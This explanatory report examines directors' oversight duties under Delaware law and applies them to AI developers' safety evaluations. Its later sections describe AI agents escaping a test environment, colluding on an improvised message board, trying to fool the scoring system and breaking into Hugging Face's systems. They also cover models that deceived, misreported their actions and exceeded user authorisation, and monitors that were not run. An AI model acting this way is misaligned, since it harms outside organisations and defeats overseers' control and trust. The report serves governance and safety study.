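In early 2015 Blue Bell, one of the largest ice cream makers in the United States, had an outbreak of listeria, a dangerous bacterium. Three people died, according to Skadden's *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). The company recalled all its products, stopped production at all its plants and laid off more than a third of its workforce, according to the Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019).

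According to VanHofwegen, the shareholder who sued in *Marchand v. Barnhill* alleged that management had received ten reports of listeria in the year before the outbreak and that none had reached the board. Troutman (2019) writes that board records contained no report or discussion of health concerns about the company's products.

The lower court dismissed the suit, but the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously revived it. According to Paul, Weiss' *Delaware Supreme Court Finds Directors May have Breached Caremark Duties* (2019), the ruling shows that a board that leaves compliance entirely to management may be failing in its duty. Food safety was "mission critical" for an ice cream company, so the directors needed their own way to monitor it. The lawyer Patrick Meson points out that the suit could go ahead although nobody had shown that the directors ignored a specific warning.

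Boeing's directors faced both kinds of claim after two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019. In September 2021 the Court of Chancery refused to dismiss most of the resulting suit. It held that the shareholders had sufficiently alleged that the board had no means of overseeing safety before the first crash and ignored warnings between the two, according to The D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021). The judge also wrote that the board had "publicly lied about if and how it monitored the 737 MAX's safety", JD Supra reports. That is unusually harsh for a ruling on a motion to dismiss, but the case never went to trial because the directors agreed to a $237.5 million settlement.

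Larkfield's board receives an evaluation report before each launch, so its monitoring system is probably sufficient to avoid this kind of claim. A developer whose directors heard about safety only when the chief executive chose to raise it would be much closer to Blue Bell's position. If Helen Toner's account of the ChatGPT launch is right, OpenAI's board had no reliable way to learn about new products in 2022, although no comparable disaster followed.

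### Clovis: a board that saw the figures

Directors who receive reports face more risk from the other kind of breach, which is ignoring a warning they have seen. The nearest precedent is the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Clovis Oncology, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (2019). Clovis's directors read technical results produced by specialists and allegedly ignored the problems in them.

Clovis was a drug company with no products on the market. Its prospects depended largely on Roci, a lung cancer drug, and AstraZeneca was racing it with a rival drug, Tagrisso. Regulators, doctors and investors judged such drugs by their response rate, the share of patients whose tumours shrank meaningfully. According to the complaint, the standard protocol Clovis had adopted for its trial allowed it to count a patient as a success only after a later scan had confirmed the shrinkage, but Clovis also counted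 unconfirmed cases.

The shareholders had used their right to inspect company records and obtained about 3,000 pages. They could therefore compare what the board saw with what the company told other people:

| Date | Response rate the board saw | Response rate the company gave outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2014 | 58%, which management expected to improve as patients had second and third scans | 58% |
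| September 2014 | 63%, including unconfirmed cases, beside Tagrisso's confirmed 70% | "Similar" to Tagrisso's |
| Late 2014 | A forecast of less than 60% by mid-March, and possibly less than 50% | 67% |
| April 2015 | Between 37.1% and 53.3%, depending on the group of patients | 59%, in a medical journal the next day |
| Autumn 2015 | 46%, labelled as partly unconfirmed | 60% |

In July 2015 every Clovis director signed a prospectus that gave the rate as 60 per cent, and the company raised more than $316 million. A week earlier, management had received a final figure of 42 per cent. In November, after questions from the Food and Drug Administration, Clovis disclosed that the confirmed rate was as low as 28 to 34 per cent. Its shares immediately lost 70 per cent of their value, and the company withdrew its application for approval the following May.

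The judge rejected the claim that Clovis had no oversight system, because a board committee was responsible for compliance with FDA rules and the directors reviewed detailed information about the trial at every meeting. But the shareholders could plausibly allege that the directors had known about the problem and done nothing, because they had seen so much of this information. One slide marked the rate "Unconfirmed", and another contrasted Roci's mixed figure with Tagrisso's confirmed one.

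The directors replied that this was a highly technical detail, and that nothing suggested they had understood it. The judge thought it reasonable to infer that they had understood it, because the protocol was well known in the industry, the company had used the response rate to raise money, and the board consisted of experts. One director taught at Harvard Medical School and had led many first trials of new drugs in people.

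This reasoning matters for AI developers that appoint technical directors. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, could hardly claim not to have understood a note about weak elicitation, while a retired general might. The difference is a poor reason to keep experts off a board, because they are also more likely to notice such a note and act on it.

Clovis's directors could also have argued that they trusted management's figures. The judge thought that, if the complaint was right, the slides and the competition from Tagrisso would have made such trust unreasonable, and refused at that stage to let the directors use Section 141(e) as a defence. Relying on a report means accepting someone else's word, so the right to rely does not cover a director who knows that the report is doubtful. A director who saw the word "Unconfirmed", understood it and said nothing did not accept management's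 word in good faith.

The ruling left important facts unsettled. Clovis argued that the FDA had accepted unconfirmed cases in interim results for drugs on an accelerated track, and that the agency's guidance was less clear than the complaint suggested. The judge also expected the shareholders to have trouble proving that the board had caused the loss, since Roci may not have worked. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the sale of shares, also brought a case over the matter. It ended in a consent decree, with penalties of $20 million for Clovis, $250,000 for its chief executive and $100,000 for its former chief financial officer. But a consent decree is a settlement, and the outside directors were not defendants in that case.

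The shareholders also accused three directors of insider trading. The judge dismissed that claim, largely because each had kept at least 96 per cent of their shares and lost money along with the other shareholders. Directors can therefore face an oversight claim even if they gained nothing by staying silent.

Larkfield's report resembles the Clovis slides in that the specialists who produced the headline figure qualified it, and the company badly wants a good result while under pressure from a competitor. But Larkfield's qualification is less serious. If the complaint was right, "Unconfirmed" meant that Clovis was breaking a rule it had accepted, whereas page 31 means only that Larkfield's score is probably too low. Larkfield's directors have also had their report for only two days, while Clovis's allegedly let the figure stand for well over a year.

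### Does the duty cover safety evaluations?

If Larkfield's model helped somebody to make a biological weapon and the company suffered for it, a shareholder who sued the directors would need to establish all of these claims:

1. Safety is central to Larkfield's business.
2. The oversight duty covers the danger that the evaluation was meant to detect.
3. The directors had a warning.
4. They ignored it in bad faith.

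Courts would probably accept the first claim, though ice cream is an imperfect comparison. Everyone who eats ice cream needs it to be free of listeria, but hardly any of Larkfield's customers care whether its model can troubleshoot work on a virus, so the company could sell a dangerous model profitably for years. But a single catastrophe could destroy a developer that sells only AI models. The claim would be harder to establish at a conglomerate such as Alphabet. Meson likewise thinks that the answer depends on the company, and gives the example of a bank, for which checks on money laundering are critical.

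The SolarWinds case makes the second claim much more doubtful. In 2020 the company discovered that Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in its software, which affected up to 18,000 customers. Its shares lost almost 40 per cent of their value. According to the complaint, the full board had not discussed cybersecurity in the 26 months before the discovery, and the company had for a time used the password "solarwinds123". The judge agreed that cybersecurity was mission critical for such a company, but he still dismissed the suit.

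One reason was that nobody had credibly alleged that SolarWinds broke the law. Historically, oversight claims had succeeded only in connection with violations of positive law, meaning binding statutes and regulations. Blue Bell was subject to food safety rules, Boeing to aviation rules and Clovis to rules on drug trials. SolarWinds' shareholders could cite only guidance from the SEC and the New York Stock Exchange, which did not prescribe how a company must protect its systems. Without a binding rule, how much to spend on keeping out criminals is a decision about business risk. Judges are reluctant to second-guess such decisions after a disaster, because almost any precaution looks worthwhile in hindsight.

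No Delaware court had held directors liable for failing to monitor business risk alone, but the judge could envision "an extreme hypothetical" in which one might. The Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics' *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management* argues that AI could plausibly present such a case because some of its risks are so extreme. That seems to misread the judge, who had in mind directors acting in bad faith rather than a very large disaster. If Larkfield's directors honestly misjudged a report and thousands of people died as a result, their mistake would still not be bad faith.

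The judge also doubted that a crime by outsiders was closely enough connected to the board. Larkfield's shareholders could have the same difficulty, since whoever made the weapon would be a criminal outside the company's control. But their case would be somewhat stronger, because SolarWinds was the hackers' victim, while Larkfield would have given the criminal the kind of help its evaluators had been testing for. The connection would be closer still if a developer's own model did the damage, as happened in some of the incidents of 2026.

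### When a safety framework becomes law

Shareholders have a stronger case if a statute covers the danger. Jenner & Block's *Evolving Caremark Duties Related to Cybersecurity Risks* concludes from the SolarWinds case that directors should oversee compliance with any cybersecurity regulations that bind their company. The same reasoning would apply to binding rules on AI.

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. It also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties.

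Suppose both laws apply to Larkfield, and its published framework promises three weeks of elicitation before any launch. A director who learns that the evaluators had only nine days knows that launching on Thursday would break the law. If she votes for the launch anyway, the SolarWinds case gives her much less protection, because a shareholder can base a claim on her knowing violation of the law instead of on business risk.

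But neither law sets a general limit on how dangerous a model may be. Developers still largely choose their own thresholds and tests. If Larkfield promised only to ask the 400 questions and to hold back any model that scored 65 per cent or more, it kept its promise. Any danger that remains at 58 per cent is then a business risk again. A board that wants to limit its legal exposure also has a reason to approve vague promises, which are hard to break, though legislators presumably did not intend this.

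The rule on misleading statements could matter more in practice, since companies usually announce that a new model is safe. Suppose the directors had read page 31 and Larkfield then told the public that its model could not help a novice. Their position would look more like that of Clovis's board, because they would have let the company leave out a qualification they knew about.

Even if the company clearly breached SB 53, shareholders must still connect the breach to its loss, which was the problem the judge foresaw in the Clovis case. If three weeks of elicitation would have raised the score only to 61 per cent, Larkfield would probably have launched the same model twelve days later, so shortening the test would have changed almost nothing.

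At a public benefit corporation, a shareholder might also argue that directors who knowingly ignored a danger to the public failed in their duty to weigh the interests of the people the company affects. The Blue Bell, Boeing, Clovis and SolarWinds cases offer little guidance on this argument because they concerned the duties of directors at ordinary companies.

### Having a warning and ignoring it

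The third claim depends on what reached the directors. At SolarWinds, an outsider had emailed the technical staff about the weak password, and a former security strategist had complained to executives. But the plaintiffs did not allege that anyone had told the board, so the judge held that the directors could not have responded to either warning in bad faith. Larkfield's directors received all 40 pages. They would struggle to argue that the warning on page 31 was hidden, because the court in *Clovis* expected directors to watch mission-critical matters closely.

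The directors would probably have been safer on this point if they had received only the slide, so the law seems to reward boards for knowing less. But directors who deliberately avoid information are acting in bad faith, and directors with no reporting system are in the same position as Blue Bell's directors. The minimum standard for a reporting system is low, however. Two committees of SolarWinds' board were responsible for cybersecurity and, according to the complaint, neither ever reported on it to the full board. The judge accepted that this was "subpar" but did not think it amounted to an utter failure to set up a system. One slide before each launch might well meet the standard too.

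An executive who kept page 31 from the board could be in more trouble than the directors. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that officers also owe an oversight duty, which Meson describes as limited to their own areas of responsibility. A safety officer who knew the test was weak and did nothing could therefore face a claim herself.

Bad faith is the hardest of the four claims to prove because it depends on what a director was thinking. Suppose one director reads page 31, asks how much a better set-up would have added to the model's score, hears "two or three points" and votes for the launch. If that answer turns out to be wrong, she has made an honest mistake. A second director acts in bad faith if he reads the same page, concludes that the model has probably crossed the threshold, and votes for the launch because the competitor is ahead.

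Minutes that record only the vote don't distinguish a director who asked questions from one who avoided asking because he didn't want the answers. *Red Flags Everywhere!*, by the law firm MoFo, advises boards to make sure that their minutes summarise what the directors discussed, what they asked and what action they ordered. This protects the first director. It should also make the second uncomfortable, since he would have to either ask or leave a record that he hadn't.

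None of these rulings concerns an AI developer. MoFo and Meson, both writing about boards and AI in 2026, derive the oversight duty from rulings on companies such as Boeing, McDonald's and the credit bureau TransUnion. If a Delaware court had ruled on an AI developer's safety evaluations, they would probably have started with that case. A suit may still be pending. For now, the claim against Larkfield's directors is an argument by analogy, and it is weakest on bad faith and, unless the company broke a statute, on how far the duty extends.

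### Which warning signs deserve the most weight

Directors can avoid liability by taking every warning seriously, but a board that stopped a launch over each one would never release anything. Directors therefore need some idea of which warnings should change their decision about a launch.

Four changes to the Larkfield story follow. The percentages use the same invented error rates as the earlier example, in which one clean report left a 2.4 per cent chance that the model was dangerous.

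| Warning sign | Possible innocent explanation | Chance that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| The company's line was 55% until the evaluators saw the score, and then became 65% | Experts had found a fault in the old line | 47% |
| An outside laboratory puts the model above the line | A false alarm, or a different set of questions | 16% |
| An evaluator objects to the conclusion in writing | Unusual caution | 11% |
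| The test took nine days instead of the planned three weeks | The team had good tools left over from the last launch | 7% |

The raised threshold is the most serious sign because the model failed under the original rule. Of the 1,000 models in the example, 170 fail the test and 80 of those are dangerous. Raising the threshold afterwards doesn't make any of them safer. Clovis allegedly did something similar by counting its results in a way its own rules did not allow. Directors should find out who proposed the change and whether that person had seen the score. A change made before anyone ran the test is a much weaker sign, because developers in such a new field have many ordinary reasons to revise a threshold.

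SB 53 requires large developers to publish any material change to a safety framework, with a justification, within 30 days. This requirement would not help Larkfield's directors before Thursday, and it might not apply if the 65 per cent figure appears only in an internal test plan.

When an outside laboratory flags a model that the company's own test cleared, the two results don't cancel out, though an executive may suggest that they do. Of the 830 models that Larkfield's test clears, the laboratory would flag 16 of the 20 dangerous ones and 81 of the 810 safe ones. A flagged model is therefore still probably safe, but its chance of being dangerous is about 16 per cent, up from the 10 per cent from which the directors started. The chance rises because, with these error rates, an alarm is stronger evidence than a clean result. If the laboratory also had more time or better tools than the company,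 the directors should worry more than the figures in the table warrant.

The figure for dissent is based on the assumption that someone on the team objects to half of the wrong reports and a tenth of the correct ones. In practice, how seriously directors should take an objection depends on its content. An evaluator who ran the test and can name the questions on which the model was clearly holding back deserves far more attention than a colleague with a general unease. Some dissenters accept the score but oppose the launch, which gives the directors no reason to doubt the finding.

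Of the four warning signs, a shortened test is the weakest evidence. The 7 per cent figure is based on the assumption of a large effect, with the rush raising the test's miss rate from 20 to 60 per cent. Evaluators nearly always want more time, so a board will see this sign before most launches. But it could be the most serious sign legally if the company's framework promised a longer test, because the directors would then know about a breach of the law. Directors should therefore check a warning against the framework as well as asking what it implies about the model.

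Warnings can share a cause, just as clean reports can. If the evaluator is objecting because the test was short, the objection and the short test count as one warning.

Larkfield's directors could look into most of these signs before Thursday by questioning the evaluators and checking the dates on the test plan to see when the passing threshold changed. But if an outside laboratory's results conflict with Larkfield's, the two teams may have to rerun their tests on the same questions, and the directors would have to postpone the launch to give them time.

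## What directors owe once evaluation reports have proved unreliable

Suppose Larkfield's directors decide not to postpone Thursday's launch, and five weeks later they learn that the evaluation report was unreliable. Their next steps depend on what went wrong, because an honest error in a biology test casts doubt on different decisions than a lie about one does.

### Three kinds of failure

In the simplest case, the finding was wrong. An outside laboratory gets the model to score 71 per cent, above the company's threshold of 65 per cent, and Larkfield's evaluators accept that their test was too weak.

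Alternatively, the evaluators may have been right, but somebody misreported their finding. They might have concluded that the model had probably crossed the threshold, and an executive then wrote "below" on the slide.

A report can also be unreliable because the evaluators did not run the test as described. For example, it might state that the test computers had no internet connection when they had one throughout.

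| Failure | Earlier decisions now in doubt | What directors can probably still trust |
|---|---|---|
| The finding was wrong | This launch, the choice of safeguards, and the launch of any other model that the same test cleared | The honesty of the evaluators and executives |
| Somebody misreported it | Every decision based on that person's word, including decisions that have nothing to do with safety | The evaluators' own documents |
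| The team did not run the test as described | Every decision based on a score from the same set-up, and the permission to run such tests | Tests that the company ran elsewhere |

A wrong finding can affect more launches than the directors expect. Suppose Larkfield cleared four earlier models with the same test, and the test turns out to miss 60 per cent of dangerous models instead of 20. On the assumptions of the earlier example, the chance that each model is dangerous rises from 2.4 to 6.9 per cent. If the four cases are independent, the chance that at least one is dangerous rises from about 9 to about 25 per cent.

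A model that is not isolated from the internet during a test can look up answers, so its score may be too high. In a test for dangerous abilities, that error is at least on the cautious side. But the model can also reach other people's computers, so the test itself may have harmed someone.

### Six steps, and which of them the law requires

Delaware law sets out no procedure for a board in this position. It requires directors to respond to warning signs in good faith and mostly leaves the form of the response to them. These steps seem reasonable after any of the three failures:

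1. Stop relying on the source for similar claims, because whatever caused the failure probably affects those claims too. This is close to a legal requirement, since Section 141(e) does not protect a director who knows that a source is unreliable.
2. List the decisions that rested on the source. Otherwise the board will correct the one decision that attracted attention and leave the others alone. This is good practice.
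3. Restrict the use of the model in the meantime, since an inquiry takes weeks and customers use the model every day. Larkfield could block questions about laboratory work without withdrawing the whole product. This is usually good practice, but it becomes a legal duty under California's SB 53 if the company's published safety framework promises it.
4. Commission an inquiry that the people under examination do not run. They know the most and must answer questions, but they also have a reason to keep the inquiry away from their own mistakes. The law does not require an inquiry of this kind, although directors who deliberately asked nothing would risk a finding of bad faith.
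5. Correct public statements, because customers and governments may be relying on them. Much of this is a legal duty. Under SB 53, Larkfield can't repeat a material claim about catastrophic risk that it now knows to be false. It is less clear whether the company must withdraw a statement that was honest when it made it. A company that is about to sell shares must also correct its prospectus, or its directors may be liable under Section 11.
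6. Decide in advance what would restore reliance. After a few weeks the pressure to resume will be strong, and almost any improvement will look sufficient. This too is good practice.

For the last step, directors can judge the team much sooner from small predictions, such as the score that outside testers will get on a particular set of questions, than from a run of good results at major launches. A team that gets a quarter of its findings wrong will still get ten right in a row about once in 18 attempts, and at one major launch every 110 days, ten findings would take three years. The same team would get thirty small predictions right in a row only about once in 5,600 attempts, provided its errors were independent.

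### The warnings before the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and of an internal research model it did not intend to release. It switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and relied on a closed environment to keep them off the internet. Agents, which are copies of a model working on separate tasks, got out of that environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

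*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which the company had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received unsolvable tasks and were looking for ways to fool the scoring system.

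OpenAI's staff had seen parts of this before, as OpenAI set out in its technical report on the incident:

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July incident were unaware of the message board |
| 27 June | An alert, which responders traced to agents using a message board during the hacking test | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run |
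| 5 July | Signs that agents had taken control of an internal software service | Staff took the service offline and fixed the known weaknesses, and testing resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | Another alert | OpenAI began stopping the tests, and the next day connected them with the break-in that Hugging Face had announced on 16 July |

This was mainly a failure of the third kind, because the isolation did not work as OpenAI had planned. It also resembled misreporting. Responders had correctly identified the message board by 27 June, but eight days later the leaders in charge did not know that it existed or why it mattered. This can happen without anyone hiding anything, and it leaves directors about as poorly informed as a false report would.

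The scores were doubtful too. The agents believed that the scoring system would check how they had obtained their answers, but as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had not included that check, so an agent could have passed by working out an answer without hacking. The scores could also understate a model's ability, because no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks and some of those may be impossible. If all of them are, a perfect hacker would score only 78 per cent. A director who saw a score of 70 without knowing this would think the model had much more room to improve than it did.

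A true statement about monitoring could also have misled a board. Before the attack, OpenAI used automated monitors to read the reasoning of many models in training and most of its internal coding agents, but it did not run them on these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the company's current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Directors who had heard in June that OpenAI monitored its models' reasoning would have needed to ask which models it monitored, and during which work.

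Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI wrote in its blog post of 26 August that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but in its technical report of the same day it wrote that they "could have". OpenAI admits a failure in the blog post but only a missed opportunity in the report. A director should ask which one the company means, because the answer affects how much the company needs to change.

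### What the two inquiries could see

According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI published its 37-page technical report on the same day that the independent research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis. Together, the two documents explain much more about what the agents did than about what the staff did.

OpenAI had the best access to the evidence, since it held the logs and employed the witnesses. It brought in advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check its key findings. But it was investigating itself, and it confined the report to technical lessons. The company says it is still reviewing how it responded to the early signs.

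Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They received about 1,300 transcripts and spoke in some depth with nine researchers. They could not question the main model, which OpenAI had locked away, or take data directly from the company's systems. OpenAI also chose the period they examined, from 26 June to 13 July, and could redact anything that was not public. The investigators reported that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits for the analysis.

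These dates left out the sighting in late May. They included the alert of 27 June, but the investigators' questions were about the agents, and OpenAI's own investigation and remedies were outside their remit. So neither report explains why on-call staff let the run continue, or why the leaders did not hear about the message board. Those questions probably matter most to directors, because the answers would help them judge whether the next warning will get through.

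Another weakness of the outside inquiry was its reliance on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had copies of Sol do much of the reading. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they could not rule out that its reports to them were deliberately false. They were open about this, and people could not have read so much in six days, but a board that commissions such an inquiry could ask the investigators to use a model from a different company.

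If a board's safety committee had commissioned the investigation, it could have set the review period to begin in May and included staff decisions. It could also have asked for the investigators' private report to OpenAI, which quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 to be quoted word for word in the public report.

### What OpenAI's directors knew

OpenAI has said a little about what its executives did during the response and almost nothing about what its directors did. The teams that dealt with the incident reported regularly to "executive leadership". The company also says that its investigation and repairs "have been subject to review" through its safety governance, and it describes the Safety and Security Committee's general role. It does not say in either of its August accounts when any director learned of the attack or what, if anything, the directors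 ordered.

"Subject to review" could mean that the committee questioned the engineers for a week, or that it had the right to question them but did not. We also do not know whether the directors had heard anything in May or June. If they had not, they would be in much the same legal position as SolarWinds' directors. Ignorance will be a weaker defence next time, because since 26 August every OpenAI director has been able to read that warnings did not reach the people who needed them. The board can therefore be expected to ask whether warnings now reach those people.

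There is no public list of the earlier decisions that depended on the faulty set-up. One that may have is the release of Sol, which took part in the attack and which OpenAI also offers to customers. OpenAI found that a model could be more than 100 times less likely to attack outside systems when it ran with the instructions and controls used in ChatGPT. The release may therefore still prove justified, but somebody has to review it.

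Such a list becomes harder to draw up as people leave. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), several senior people who had worked on safety had recently left OpenAI by mid-August, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems. Their departures may have been unrelated to the incident, but a board that wants to know why the company trusted a test should interview the people who approved it before they leave.

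OpenAI did better at correcting its public statements. It disclosed its part in the attack on 21 July, the day after it made the connection. It then added dated updates to the top of that announcement on 29 July and 26 August (OpenAI, 2026), so readers can see what it added later. Rewriting the original text would have made it much harder to tell what the company had known at the time.

### The pauses and the conditions for restarting

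OpenAI stopped all training and use of the internal model on 25 July. On 7 August it announced it had paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Later that month it said it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for its latest models intended for release. That pause lasted two weeks. Its largest planned training run remained on hold until 28 August.

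OpenAI said it was tightening its safeguards because of both the July incident and the ability of its next model, Astra. The difference between these reasons matters to a board because the incident showed that OpenAI could not trust its test environment, whereas the company slowed Astra because it took its test results seriously. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that Astra might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

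A fixed-length pause does not ensure that anyone has fixed anything. Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, made a similar point when she welcomed the August pause, arguing that developers need "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, which is different from a set delay. Axios noted that nothing guarantees they will take that time.

OpenAI now requires monitoring of the model's reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools in this kind of training or in an evaluation. It must also stop risky code from reaching the internet. For Astra and similar models, OpenAI added an alignment evaluation that can block internal use.

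The most useful change is that OpenAI now expects staff to pause the work if a severe alert goes off and they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false. On 27 June the run continued because nobody thought stopping it was necessary. Under the new rule, staff would have had to show that the alert was false to keep it running. Staff who want to continue a test could still be too quick to call an alert false, so the committee could ask for a monthly list of these decisions and have an auditor check some of them.

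OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August, once the new requirements were in place, and appears to have judged for itself that it had met them. Within a month the company had stopped training its latest models again. It had also disclosed that its models had accessed public information on the websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

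The second halt could mean that the August conditions were too weak, that better monitoring had found problems the company would previously have missed, or both. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. This is a poor condition because the people who decide whether they are confident are usually the ones who want to resume. A board could instead require something that a third party can check, such as a month in which hired attackers fail to escape the test environment.

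### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic announced that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests it had misconfigured. Axios reports that Meta has disclosed similar incidents.

Anthropic's review of past test runs, which uncovered the breaches, carried out the second step thoroughly because it covered every run in a large set, not only those that had already caused trouble. But Anthropic's staff did the review, so the company was judging its own work. METR's employees have had an office at Anthropic since October and could now check a sample of the runs that the company cleared.

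The breaches were a failure of the third kind, like OpenAI's, but the weakness was different. OpenAI's agents exploited previously unknown flaws in a service it had tested. These breaches came from a misconfiguration, an error in setting up the test that somebody could in principle have caught with a checklist. The same people may have made the same error in other tests.

In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had halted external evaluations of hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. These steps protected other companies' systems, but while outside tests are suspended, a board has less independent evidence about the models the company continues to develop. Directors who approve such a halt should ask what they will rely on until the tests resume, and whether any release can wait until then.

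None of this shows when Anthropic's directors learned of the breaches or whether they ordered the halt. The board has a safety and risk committee, which should hear about a breach of three organisations within days. Board minutes would answer both questions if shareholders obtained them, as Clovis's shareholders obtained that company's records.

### A model that OpenAI did not release

GPT-6.1 Astra is a useful contrast because OpenAI acted on bad test results, shelving a release planned for October 2026. Internal tests found that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always accurately disclose what it had done, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). It also tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking with them.

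Saachi Jain, who now heads safety systems at OpenAI, said that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar". She described a trade-off between staying within the user's instructions and avoiding laziness, which means giving up when a task becomes difficult. Astra was better than earlier models on laziness. The tests could measure both qualities, but somebody still had to decide how much danger from unauthorised behaviour was acceptable in exchange for more persistence.

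CBS News attributes the decision to OpenAI, but who made it there is not public. The chief executive normally decides, but the Safety and Security Committee could have intervened, and OpenAI's researchers had also raised concerns. The lesson for other boards depends on who was decisive. If the executives acted alone, the case shows they were willing to give up a launch, whereas if the committee insisted, it is the best evidence so far that the committee can stop a product. The two delays Zico Kolter described in court don't settle the question, because he testified in May, before the decision.

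Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, praises the "seemingly unilateral" decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it. This is a fair objection, since the public bears much of the risk and has no say. But a regulator who decided how much danger is acceptable would still rely on other people's evaluations. The regulator would probably start with the same internal tests, and would need the same answers about how OpenAI had run them.

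### Whether harsh consequences discourage honest reports

Each of the six steps adds to the work and delay that follow when someone reports a problem. OpenAI says its response to the July incident took substantial engineering effort and delayed its research. An engineer who knows that reporting a strange message could stop her colleagues' work for weeks has a reason to dismiss it as unimportant.

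Companies have a similar reason not to invite outsiders in. Wijk and colleagues say they worried that their report might discourage developers from asking for help after serious incidents, and that this affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, but the public may have received a gentler report than investigators who did not need another invitation would have written. A board does not have to accept a gentler report, because it can order an inquiry whether or not the executives would welcome one.

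The opposing argument is that failures without consequences repeat. OpenAI's agents reached the internet in May and again in July, within two days of the restart. But more punishment would not obviously have helped. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm and responders traced it to the message board, but the on-call staff let the run continue. If OpenAI had stopped the run that day, it might have prevented the attack without blaming anybody.

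A company's record depends both on how many faults people report and on how many of those it fixes. Suppose ten serious faults occur in a year, staff report nine, and managers fix three. If harsher treatment frightens staff into reporting only five, but managers fix four of those, the company is slightly safer. These numbers are invented, and different ones would favour leniency. The best result would come from getting nine reports and fixing most of them.

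A board can make it safer to report problems by attaching the consequences to tests and models instead of to the people who report them. The faulty test stops automatically, the company sets aside its scores, and the person who spoke up loses nothing, even if she caused the fault. Only people who conceal a fault or ignore a report of one face dismissal or lose bonuses. Concealment will sometimes be hard to tell from an honest misjudgement, and an engineer whose report causes a long pause will still be unpopular. Automatic monitors help somewhat because they raise alerts without anyone having to decide to report a fault.

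Suppose a Larkfield engineer admits that she left the test computers connected to the internet. The directors should discard the test score, suspend the other tests that used the same set-up, and make sure nobody penalises her. If they then learn that the chief executive had known about the connection for a month, they should stop relying on anything else he has told them about safety until someone has checked it.
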